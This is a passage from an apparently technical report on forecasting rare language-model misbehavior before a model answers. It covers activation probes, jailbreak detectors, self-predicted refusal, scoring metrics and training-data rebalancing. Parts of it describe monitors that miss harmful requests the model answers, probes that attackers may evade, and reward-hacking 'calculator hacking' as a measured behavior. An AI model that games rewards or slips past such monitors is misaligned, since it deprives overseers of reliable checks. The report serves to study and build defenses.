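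*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) uses a logistic regression or a small neural network to estimate the probability of an error. The features are the mean and highest surprisal in a sentence, the entropy, and two related measures. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

The target was again plain error, on five data sets that test whether a model understands figures of speech such as idioms and metaphors. Simpler features, such as the average log probability of the sentence, often caught no errors on the hardest data sets, giving an F1 score of zero. The new features scored higher on every data set. The gains were clearest for very small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, which also made more errors. For larger models, measuring surprise at the idiom itself helped, but someone must first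 mark the idiom. A request that might lead to misbehavior may have no single phrase to mark.

Surprise may also be a poor predictor of misbehavior in general. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, may contain garbled text that stands out. But a request for a phishing e-mail can use ordinary words, as can the simple sums that trigger calculator hacking.

Researchers working on self-driving cars have applied the same idea to camera images. They use "misbehavior" to mean that the car leaves the road or hits something, which this report calls a failure rather than misbehavior. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues presented SelfOracle, a monitor built around an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on images from normal driving,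 so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle uses the difference between the original and rebuilt images, called the reconstruction error, as its warning signal.

The developer sets the alarm threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving and picking the level that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, would exceed. This requires no examples of crashes, which helps when failures are rare. However, it controls only the false alarm rate and doesn't estimate how many failures the monitor will catch. Even at a 1% rate, one independent check per second would interrupt normal driving with a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. In a simulator with added fog, rain, snow and darkness, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, up to six seconds ahead.

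Later monitors measured the driving network's own uncertainty. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested deep ensembles, in which several separately trained copies of the network process the same image and their disagreement triggers the alarm. The ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms and outperformed the autoencoder. One likely reason is that disagreement about how to steer is more closely related to failure than the strangeness of a scene is, since a strange scene can be safe to drive through and a familiar one can be dangerous.

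### Probes on the model's activations

A developer can also predict a language model's behavior from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, did this mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. For each training input, they stored the activations of the 18th of the model's 32 layers at the input's last token. They then let the model answer, labeled its behavior, and trained a linear classifier to predict that label from the stored activations. For a new input, the model only has to read the text, and the classifier predicts the behavior before the model generates the first token of its answer.

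Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train the probe. Its position in the question mattered more than the number of examples. Predictions from activations in the first quarter of the question were close to chance, and accuracy jumped near the final token.

Some probes were unreliable across a whole data set but accurate when they were confident, so Ashok and May allowed them to abstain. On a separate validation set, let pᵢ be the highest probability that the probe gives to any behavior on input i. They choose the lowest threshold q for which

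(number of correct predictions with pᵢ ≥ q) / (number of predictions with pᵢ ≥ q) ≥ 0.9.

Suppose the probe's highest probability is at least 0.7 on 600 of 1,000 validation inputs, and the probe is right on 528 of them, or 88%, which is below the required 90%. If the highest probability is at least 0.8 on 400 inputs and the probe is right on 364 of them, or 91%, then a threshold of 0.8 is acceptable. The system then gives a forecast only for inputs that meet this threshold, which is about 40% of them. If no threshold reaches 90%, the system never gives a forecast.

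Ashok and May present this as a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach guarantees to predictions. The guarantees require the validation inputs and the new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Inputs from a random split of one data set meet this condition, but messages sent after a release may not.

Even with exchangeable inputs, the usual theorem guarantees only how often a set of candidate labels contains the right one, averaged over all inputs. It does not automatically guarantee 90% accuracy among the inputs that pass a threshold chosen in this way. The rule is also easy to satisfy when misbehavior is rare. If the model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, a probe that always predicts good behavior is right 99% of the time.

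In the table below, coverage is the share of inputs that received a forecast, and consistency is the share of those forecasts that matched what the model did.

| Behavior that the probe predicted | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Declining unanswerable questions (KnownUnknown data set) | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions (SelfAware data set) | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing malicious prompts (WildJailbreak data set) | 83% | over 90% |
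| Failing to follow a required data format, JSON | over 8% on two data sets, none on a third | at least 84% |

The predicted outcome was refusal in the first three rows and plain error in the last. The 84% is below the 90% target, so the threshold did not always give the intended accuracy. Coverage was high on WildJailbreak because the setting was fairly easy. The prompts were either malicious or benign, and the model was explicitly told to refuse the malicious ones.

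The final version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, predicts actual misbehavior as well as refusal. Its probes identify inputs on which a jailbreak will succeed, and a warning system built on them cuts jailbreaking by 91%. This is among the best evidence that a forecast made before the model's first token can be useful. However, blocking every request would cut jailbreaking by 100%, so the reduction has to be weighed against the number of harmless requests the system stops. The result also doesn't show how well the probes would work against attackers who know about them.

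Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, use a training target closer to input risk. They sample several answers to each prompt, group them by meaning, and score how much they vary, with extra weight on safety. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B learns to predict that score from the prompt alone, so once trained it needs only a single reading of the prompt instead of repeated sampling. A model that always complies with a harmful request is risky but shows no variation, which may be why the score has to take safety into account. Because the data mixed 9,697 harmful prompts with 7,000 benign ones, a probe can perform well by recognizing harmful requests, even if it can't tell which of them the model will answer.

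Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but the probes' accuracy was close to chance. Their explanation is that a probe can use only what the activations contain, and if the model doesn't know the right answer, its activations contain nothing that marks its own answer as wrong. Probes could fail in the same way on rules that depend on outside facts. For example, if a model recommends two medicines without knowing that they are dangerous together, its activations may contain no sign of the danger.

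That limit is probably not absolute. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) predicted the same target, correctness, using linear probes trained on activations from after the question and before the answer. A model's activations may reflect that a question is obscure even when the model can't answer it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues found that the features that predicted correctness most reliably were those with a causal role in producing the answer.

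Ashok and May's probes also did worse on inputs that led to longer answers, although the correlation was weak, at about −0.06. A long answer gives the model more opportunities to behave differently than forecast. This matters for agents, which may take hundreds of steps after reading one instruction.

One remedy is to keep monitoring the answer as the model writes it, but an alarm that does this may score well without giving early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared several such alarms on the open model Apertus. Alarms that went off at random had an AUROC of 0.89 for separating failed answers from successful ones, but scored only 0.0002 on a measure of timely warning. Their AUROC was probably high because failed answers were longer and gave the alarms more chances to go off. A rule that raised the alarm only when an answer hit its length limit had an AUROC of 0.999 and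 a warning score of zero. The best probe had almost the same AUROC, 0.998, but a warning score of 0.70. A forecast made before the first token avoids this problem but has less information to use.

### Asking the model whether it will refuse

The easiest forecaster to build is the model itself, because it requires no training or access to activations. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, showed four models each request and asked them to predict whether they would refuse it, with a confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent the request in a new conversation, without the prediction, and compared the answer with the forecast. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from plainly safe to clearly harmful, and each had two paraphrases.

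| Model | Correct predictions | Sensitivity (d′) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | 0.216 |

Sensitivity measures how well a model separates the requests it will refuse from those it will answer, whatever its general tendency to predict refusal. The formula is

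d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the recall for refusals, and the false alarm rate is their false positive rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A hit rate of 95% with a false alarm rate of 5% gives a d′ of about 3.3. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

Llama's sensitivity was close to that of the Claude models, but it predicted refusal far too often. On requests that it nearly always answered, only 68.7% of its predictions were correct. Sonnet 4.5's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. It gave the highest rating on 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Confidence was a poor guide for GPT-5.2, which made 80% of its errors at the highest rating.

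These accuracies look less impressive when compared with a simple rule that predicts refusal for every request at levels 4 and 5. The models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests (level 3) and 57% of the likely harmful ones (level 4). If they answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, the rule would be right about 93% of the time. High accuracy on this set therefore doesn't require much self-knowledge, because the wording of most requests makes it easy to predict whether a model will refuse.

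Accuracy was much lower, between 56% and 79%, on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Such requests were uncommon, and almost none had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that models are rarely inconsistent about whether to refuse a request. But each request had only three versions, and with one answer to each, the refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With 20 answers per request, Larsen found far more variation. Accuracy also depended on the definition of refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%.

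For a developer, the most worrying error is when a model predicts that it will refuse and then complies. Sonnet 4 made this error 60 times and the opposite one 3 times. Some of the 60 answers may have been harmless, because the model was predicting refusal rather than harm and many of the requests had legitimate uses. Still, someone who relied on its predictions would have expected more refusals than occurred. A yes-or-no prediction, like a majority label, also hides small risks.

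### The formula from George Washington University

In October 2026, two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, published a formula in the journal *Patterns*, and it drew wide press coverage. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* described it as predicting when a chatbot will "go rogue". According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), it was right in 18 of 19 cases on seven openly available models. Two preprints from earlier in the year explain the formula and describe the 19 cases.

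The formula compares three vectors, or lists of numbers, taken from the model's activations. C represents the conversation so far, B is the average for six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The formula compares them using dot products. The dot product C·D is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it is large when C and D point in similar directions. Language models use dot products to set how much attention each part of the text gets, so Johnson and Huo reason that the next statement will resemble whichever group's average has the larger dot product with C.

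If C·D is greater than C·B, the formula predicts undesirable content at once. Otherwise the answer starts well, and each desirable statement moves the conversation closer to B. If B overlaps more with D than with itself, so that B·D is greater than B·B, this movement eventually tips the answer over. The predicted number of desirable statements before that point is

n* = (C·B − C·D) / (B·D − B·B) × exp(C·B − B·B),

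rounded up. If B·D is smaller than B·B, an answer that starts well stays that way. For example, with C = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), the four dot products are C·B = 0.32, C·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. The formula gives 0.998, so the answer should turn undesirable after one good statement.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, May 2026 preprint) reports the test on seven models. The oldest is GPT-2, from 2019, which had no safety training, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. Each model received three loaded questions, making 21 cases: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?" The formula correctly predicted in 19 cases whether undesirable content would come immediately or later. Without two cases close to the boundary, it was right in 18 of 19, the figure reported in the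 press.

Undesirable content usually came immediately, so a forecaster that always predicts immediate tipping is a better baseline for this result than the coin toss Johnson and Huo use. The February preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), makes this comparison for six of the models. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, and always predicting immediate tipping was right in 13. The procedure makes its prediction after the model has produced one token, so, like *ForeSight*, it is a borderline case of forecasting.

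The formula's target also differs somewhat from misbehavior. The formula classifies content by its similarity to the sample phrases, and in two of the 18 cases it counted negated statements such as "The Earth is not flat" as undesirable. It also predicts when one nearly deterministic answer will change, not the probability of misbehavior over many random answers. Johnson and Huo could not calculate the formula for ChatGPT-4o because they had no access to the model's activations. They could only note that published results on its harmful answers fit the general pattern.

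Their evidence on the effect of earlier conversation may be more useful to someone building a forecaster. Europa Press reports that they asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. All of the answers were undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The May preprint also analyzes 207,443 chatbot replies from real conversations with 19 people who had come to harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable was the strongest predictor of an undesirable next reply, with an odds ratio of 4.7. An undesirable last message from the user had an odds ratio of 2.7, and the length of the conversation made almost no difference. The sample of 19 people is small and unusual, and these figures do not test the formula's vectors. But they suggest that a forecaster that uses only the user's latest message would miss much of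 what determines the risk.

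## Scoring forecasts when misbehavior is rare

A forecaster that scores almost perfectly on a test set where half the inputs lead to misbehavior can still raise 30 false alarms for every correct flag in real use. This can happen even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same, because misbehavior is much rarer in real use than in the test set.

The measured rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 is 352 per million inputs. On a million inputs with that rate of misbehavior, a forecaster with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 317 of the 352 and miss 35. It would also raise 9,996 false alarms on the 999,648 harmless inputs. The table compares its scores on these inputs with its scores on a balanced test set.

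| Score | Real mix (352 in a million) | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 3.1% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy of a rule that flags nothing | 99.96% | 50% |

Precision falls because it depends on the base rate. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

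precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the forecaster would need a false positive rate of about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of its current rate.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the forecaster classifies correctly, is the least informative score in the table. The forecaster's accuracy is 99.0%, which is worse than the 99.96% achieved by always predicting no misbehavior. Researchers met this problem long ago in medical data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography dataset on which a decision tree was about 97% accurate, while always predicting the more common class was 97.68% accurate.

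The forecaster in the example is still quite informative. An input it flags is 87 times as likely as an average input to lead to misbehavior. Whether that is good enough depends on the downsides of acting on a flag. The scores below differ mainly in how much of this they show.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation

Let TP be the number of catches, FP the false alarms, FN the misses, and TN the harmless inputs that the forecaster leaves alone. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

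F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the forecaster flagged the input and whether the model misbehaved:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is 1 for perfect flags, about 0 for random ones, and negative for flags that are worse than random.

F1 comes from research on document search, where nobody can count the irrelevant pages that a search engine rightly left out, so its formula has no TN. Yao and Shepperd (2021), in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, object that software teams do care about the files they can safely skip, and that guessing has no fixed F1 score. On a balanced test set, flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.67. In their most extreme example, 39 of 40 components are defective,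 and a predictor flags 35 of those plus the only clean one. Its F1 is 0.93, although it does slightly worse than guessing.

To find out how much the choice between F1 and MCC matters in practice, Yao and Shepperd collected 38 defect prediction studies that reported both scores. These contained 12,471 comparisons in which one predictor beat another on the same data. In 2,737 of them, or 21.95%, the predictor with the higher F1 had the lower MCC. An earlier version of the analysis, *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (Yao, 2020), found the same disagreement in 23% of 4,017 comparisons from eight studies.

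Reversals were most common where the two predictors were close. Yao and Shepperd sorted the comparisons into thirds by the difference in F1. They write that in the third with the smallest differences, below 0.031, a result is as likely as not to point the wrong way, but their counts show 1,364 reversals in 4,080 comparisons, or one in three. The 0.5 they cite is the odds of a reversal, one for every two agreements. In the third with the largest differences, 11% of comparisons reversed. Small differences are common, since the median gap between two predictors was 0.06 in F1.

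A reversal shows that two scores disagree, but does not show that F1 is the one in error. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue against F1 for classification in general. They point out that MCC is high only when a predictor does well in all four cells of the table of outcomes.

For rare misbehavior the case is weaker. Yao and Shepperd's worst examples have very many positives or very few, and in the 40-component case 39 components were defective. When positives are very rare, TN is so large that it nearly cancels out of the MCC formula, leaving

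MCC ≈ √(precision × recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and MCC is then their geometric mean. The harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers, so the two scores can rank forecasters differently. Suppose a rival flags only 352 of the million inputs and catches 35, so that its precision and recall are both about 10%. Its F1 is higher than the original forecaster's (0.10 against 0.06), but its MCC is lower (0.10 against 0.17). The original forecaster makes 282 more catches and raises 9,679 more false alarms, and neither score can show whether the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms.

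MCC also depends on the base rate. The forecaster's MCC falls from 0.89 to 0.17 between the two columns of the table, although the forecaster itself is unchanged. Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni find that on very imbalanced data MCC looks too pessimistic and AUROC too optimistic. *Comparing φ and the F-measure as Performance Metrics for Software-related Classifications* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2022) recommends always reporting the share of positives alongside F1. It makes sense to do the same for MCC.

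### Scores that cover every threshold

Unlike F1 and MCC, AUROC needs no threshold. It also does not depend on the base rate, which is both an advantage and a weakness. *On the reliability of the area under the ROC curve* (Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni, 2023) reports that AUROC and MCC agree well on balanced data but agree less as the data become more imbalanced, with AUROC making performance look better than MCC does.

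One minus the AUROC is the average share of harmless inputs that rank above a misbehaving one. When misbehavior is rare, even an AUROC of 0.99 means that, among a million inputs, about 10,000 harmless ones rank above the average misbehaving one.

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. A developer with a million inputs can rarely tolerate a false positive rate above 1%, so only the first hundredth of the curve's width matters, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the area. Suppose two forecasters both have 90% recall at a false positive rate of 1%. At a stricter threshold that flags only 0.01% of harmless inputs, or 100 of them, one catches 176 misbehaving inputs and the other catches 18, so their precision is 64% and 15%. Yet if their curves match at all false positive rates above 1%, their AUROCs differ by less than 0.01.

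Yao and Shepperd reject AUROC for another reason. It describes a whole family of classifiers, one for each threshold, but a team can use only one of them. This objection applies less to an early comparison of forecasters, before the team has chosen a threshold.

A precision-recall curve clearly shows the difference between the two forecasters. It plots precision against recall as the threshold varies, so it focuses on the flagged inputs. The area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the base rate, here 0.00035, for random flagging. A paper recommending this measure for imbalanced data has more than 5,000 citations, but fewer than one in ten of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues audited used it. The curve also has drawbacks. It changes with the base rate, so areas from test sets with different base rates can't be compared. At low recall, it depends on a few correctly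 flagged inputs and can jump sharply when one more input misbehaves. Like AUROC, it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Judging stated probabilities takes a score that uses them. The simplest is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the forecaster states a risk f for an input whose true risk is p, its expected score on that input is

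p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the first is smallest when f = p, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called proper. The logarithmic loss used to train forecasters is also proper, but F1 and accuracy are not.

A proper score has to be computed over all the inputs. If it is computed only over the rare cases, the best possible forecast is always 100%, because the event happened in every one of them. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) criticizes an earlier study that computed the Brier score this way and concluded that its probabilities had improved.

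Even a proper score is hard to interpret when misbehavior is rare. The next table gives total losses over the million inputs for four ways of stating the risk. The last two use the example forecaster's flags. The actual misbehavior rate is 3.07% on flagged inputs and 0.0035% on the others.

| Stated risk | Total Brier loss | Total logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for every input | 352.0 | infinite |
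| 0.0352% for every input | 351.9 | 3,151 |
| 3.07% if flagged, 0.0035% if not | 342.3 | 1,810 |
| 50% if flagged, 0.0035% if not | 2,613 | 7,542 |

Brier scores for rare misbehavior are meaningful only when compared with the score of a forecaster that always states the base rate. Divided by a million, the first three scores all round to 0.0003 or 0.0004, which would look excellent to a reader who knows only that random guessing scores 0.25. Compared with the base-rate forecaster, the calibrated forecaster has 2.7% less Brier loss and 43% less logarithmic loss. These figures differ so much because the Brier score depends on differences between probabilities, and the difference between 0.0352% and 0.0035% is tiny, while the logarithmic loss depends on their ratio, which is about ten. The logarithmic loss is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a risk is one in 3,000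 or one in 30,000, but it becomes infinite if the model misbehaves even once on an input with a stated risk of zero.

The last row has the same flags as the row above it, so its recall, precision, F1, MCC and AUROC are identical. Only its stated risk is wrong, but that makes both proper scores much worse.

Neither loss separates poor ranking from poor calibration, so many researchers also report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and average the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. When misbehavior is rare, nearly every forecast is below 10% and lands in the same bin. A forecaster that made random forecasts around 0.0352% would therefore have an ECE of about zero. Bins bounded by powers of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%, would show that its forecasts don't match the observed frequencies.

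### Rebalancing the training data

A common response to rare positives is to change the training data so that they are no longer rare. Undersampling discards most of the harmless examples, while oversampling repeats the positive ones. SMOTE, a 2002 method cited by more than 34,000 works, creates new positives by choosing a random point on the line between a positive example and one of its nearest positive neighbors.

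The largest test of rebalancing comes from software defect prediction. In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques on the Performance and Interpretation*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) trained seven kinds of classifier on 101 data sets, with and without rebalancing, and tested them on data that kept its natural class mix. Undersampling raised recall by 18 percentage points on average, SMOTE by 10 and oversampling by 7. Precision fell by as much as 57 points. AUROC hardly changed (the middle half of the changes lay between −0.8 and +0.5 points), and MCC changed only slightly more.

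One would expect this if rebalancing mostly acts like a lower threshold. The classifiers flagged every file with a predicted defect probability above 0.5. After rebalancing, more files exceeded 0.5, both defective and clean, but their ranking changed little.

Tuning SMOTE was an exception. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues chose the number of neighbors separately for each data set, the median AUROC rose by 13 to 20 points for four of the classifiers. A later benchmark by Intharah and colleagues gives reason for caution. For two strong learners, random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE did not improve AUROC over no resampling, and ten variants of SMOTE did not improve it over plain SMOTE. SMOTE's results also depended on the score used. Across all the learners tested, it beat no resampling in 83.5% of cases by G-mean, which combines recall with the share of negatives not flagged, but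 in only 34.3% by the area under the precision-recall curve.

Rebalancing also changes what a model appears to have learned. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues measured each metric's importance by shuffling its values and counting how many more errors the classifier made. In random forests, 68% to 71% of the most important metrics after rebalancing had also been the most important before it, compared with 55% to 62% in logistic regression and only 23% to 34% in neural networks. They advise against rebalancing whenever a team wants to know why code is defective. A developer who rebalances and then uses the model to identify which features make a prompt risky could be misled in the same way.

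Song, Guo and Shepperd (2018), in *A Comprehensive Investigation of the Role of Imbalanced Learning*, report more mixed results. They tried 16 methods for handling imbalance with seven classifiers, and only about 52% of the combinations significantly improved MCC. The gains were larger on more imbalanced data. But the median data set in their survey had about four clean components for each defective one, while the ratio in the calculator-hacking example is 2,840 to 1. None of this evidence therefore comes from data with an imbalance close to that of rare misbehavior.

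Studies that propose a new rebalancing method are a poor guide to how well the method works. Of 69 such papers in Intharah and colleagues' audit, 68 reported their own method as the best, and the exception was the only one that had registered its protocol in advance. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applied studies rebalance the whole data set before splitting off a test set, which puts copies or near-copies of test examples in the training data. More than 20 studies predicting premature birth reported near-perfect scores that fell sharply once other researchers split the data before rebalancing.

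### Why rebalancing distorts the stated risk

A model trained on half positives and half negatives learns probabilities for that mix. Suppose a developer keeps every misbehaving input and a random share s of the harmless ones. For any kind of input, the number of positives stays the same and the number of negatives is multiplied by s, so the odds of misbehavior rise by a factor of 1/s. In the running example, the developer keeps 352 of the 999,648 harmless inputs, so s is about 0.00035. An input with a true risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. In the balanced data its odds are nearly 29 to 1, and a perfectly trained model will predict a risk of 97%.

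Because s is known, one can undo the shift. If the model trained on undersampled data states a risk g, then

true risk = s × g / (1 − g + s × g),

which turns the 97% back into 1%. The formula raises or lowers all forecasts without reordering them. It therefore cannot affect AUROC, and a developer who only wants more flags could leave the data alone and lower the threshold.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested rebalancing on medical data. They predicted which of 3,369 women with ovarian tumors had cancer; 20% did. With the original training data and a threshold of 50%, logistic regression caught only 31% of the cancers. Rebalancing the training data raised that to around 70%, and so did lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. AUROC was about 0.8 in every case. But the rebalanced models overestimated risk so much that, for some treatment thresholds, using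 them would have been worse than treating nobody.

In their simulations with a 1% event rate, rebalanced models overstated the odds by a typical factor of 90 or more, close to the factor of 99 expected from the formula. Adjusting only the regression's constant term corrected the average predicted risk. They conclude that rebalancing and then correcting the model is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, which it never did in their tests. None of the 71 studies in Intharah and colleagues' audit reported any measure of calibration, so their results would not have revealed this kind of error.

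Undersampling can still be useful, for example to avoid training on millions of nearly identical harmless inputs, but the correction has to suit the resampling method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that the formula does not work after SMOTE. The invented examples change what a typical positive looks like as well as how many positives there are. Recalibration did work. It fits a simple curve that maps the model's forecasts to observed frequencies on held-out data. One such curve cut the average ECE of SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, below the 0.052 of models trained without resampling.

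In Liu's most dramatic result, expected calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395 after undersampling a data set with 70 negatives for each positive. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set shrinking to about 50 examples, because a control model trained on equally few examples did just as badly. But the control model's training set was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed ratio of positives to negatives.

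The usual recalibration curve, Platt scaling, needs care as well. It fits a logistic regression with the model's stated probability as its only feature. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this cannot correct a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly. The correct relation is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln s + ln[g / (1 − g)],

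where p is the true risk. It is a straight line in the log odds of g, and Platt scaling assumes a straight line in g itself. Using the log odds as the feature solves the problem for a perfect model. For imperfect ones, Phelps and colleagues recommend a flexible curve in place of the line.

Recalibration on rare misbehavior needs a lot of held-out data, since 100,000 inputs at the example's base rate contain only about 35 positives. The formula needs no held-out data, but it assumes that the developer dropped harmless inputs at random. Many training sets for safety classifiers combine a list of harmful requests with a sample of ordinary chat. Selection then depends on each input's topic as well as on the model's response, so no single value of s describes it.

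### Which positives count

All these scores depend on which inputs count as positives. Safety classifiers that screen requests are usually tested on a list of harmful requests, each counted as a positive. For a risk forecast, though, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses counts as a negative.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) measured how much this distinction matters. It tested seven classifiers, four that read only the text of a request and three that read the activations of the model they protect. Karne set each classifier to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, and sampled the protected model eight times on each of 647 harmful requests. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once.

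All seven classifiers had higher recall on the requests the model refused than on those it answered. In the condition where the model answered the most requests, recall on refused requests was 1.1 to 6.4 times recall on answered ones. The classifier with the largest gap by this measure caught 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. Most of the classifiers still had an AUROC above 0.85 for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones.

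A classifier's overall recall can hide low recall on the harmful requests that a model answers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful requests, a model refuses 900 and answers 100. A classifier catches 90% of the refused requests and 30% of the answered ones. A developer might accept its overall recall of 84%, but it misses 70 of the 100 requests that lead to harm. If its flags are used to forecast misbehavior, 810 of the 840 are false alarms, because the model refuses those requests.

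Karne argues that catching a request the model would have refused anyway adds nothing. That is slightly too strong, because refusal is a matter of probability. Eight refusals in a row are compatible with a risk as high as 31%, by the same calculation that gives the 3/p rule for large samples. A request that the model refuses 95 times in 100 is also worth flagging if thousands of people send it. When a developer has measured input risks by repeated sampling, a better measure than either recall is

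risk-weighted recall = (sum of the risks of flagged inputs) / (sum of the risks of all inputs).

A forecast can be scored by the share of expected misbehaviors that fall on flagged inputs. This is the sum of misbehavior probabilities over the flagged inputs, divided by the sum over all inputs. Requests that the model reliably refuses add almost nothing to either sum, so scoring doesn't require a cutoff for how many refusals make a request count as refused.

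### The figures to report

No single number is enough to judge a forecaster of rare misbehavior. A report on one should contain at least the following:

- The number of test inputs, the number that led to misbehavior, and the base rate expected in real use. If the test set has a different mix, the precision formula gives the precision to expect at the real base rate, provided that the harmless test inputs resemble real ones.
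- The four counts TP, FP, FN and TN at the threshold the developer means to use. Yao and Shepperd ask for these because readers can work out precision, recall, F1 and MCC from them.
- Uncertainty ranges for recall and the false positive rate. Catching 18 of 20 misbehaving inputs gives a recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. By the 3/p rule, finding no false alarms among 10,000 harmless inputs would still allow about 300 in a million.
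- The precision-recall curve, with the base rate marked on it. AUROC can go beside it but should not replace it.
- A proper score next to the score of a forecaster that always states the base rate, and a comparison of stated with observed risk in bands bounded by powers of ten. If the developer rebalanced the training data, these figures should come from after the correction.
- Recall on harmful requests that the model answers, separately from those it refuses, or risk-weighted recall where repeated samples exist.

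## Testing a forecaster against simple rules and later data

Even correctly calculated scores overstate a forecaster's value if the test was too easy. Defect prediction researchers reported progress for years before anyone checked whether their predictors could beat a rule based only on file size. Many also trained their predictors on code written after the test code.

### Ranking code by size

A new software project has no record of past bugs to learn from. Much research on bug prediction therefore studies cross-project prediction, which trains a predictor on some projects and applies it to another. Because projects differ, researchers have proposed increasingly elaborate ways to adjust for the differences.

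*How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018) compared these methods with two rules that need no training. ManualDown treats the largest modules (files or classes) as the most likely to be defective, since more code leaves more room for bugs. ManualUp starts with the smallest modules. The researchers ran both rules on the public data sets used in earlier papers and compared the results with the scores in those papers. The size rules matched or beat most of the methods. Chen (2019) reported a similar result in *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* for the harder case where the two projects record different metrics. Five recent methods were not significantly better than simple rules of this kind on two standard measures.

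Ni, Xia and colleagues (2020) objected in *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction* that scores copied from different papers may not be comparable, so they ran the leading methods and the size rules under the same conditions. One of these rules, ManualDown, still beat the existing methods in most cases on measures that ignore inspection effort, but it did so by flagging more code and raising more false alarms. Ni and colleagues then built EASC, which combines a classifier's output with module size. Across 82 projects, EASC matched or beat ManualDown in most cases, and they concluded that trained predictors were more promising.

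### Comparing at equal effort

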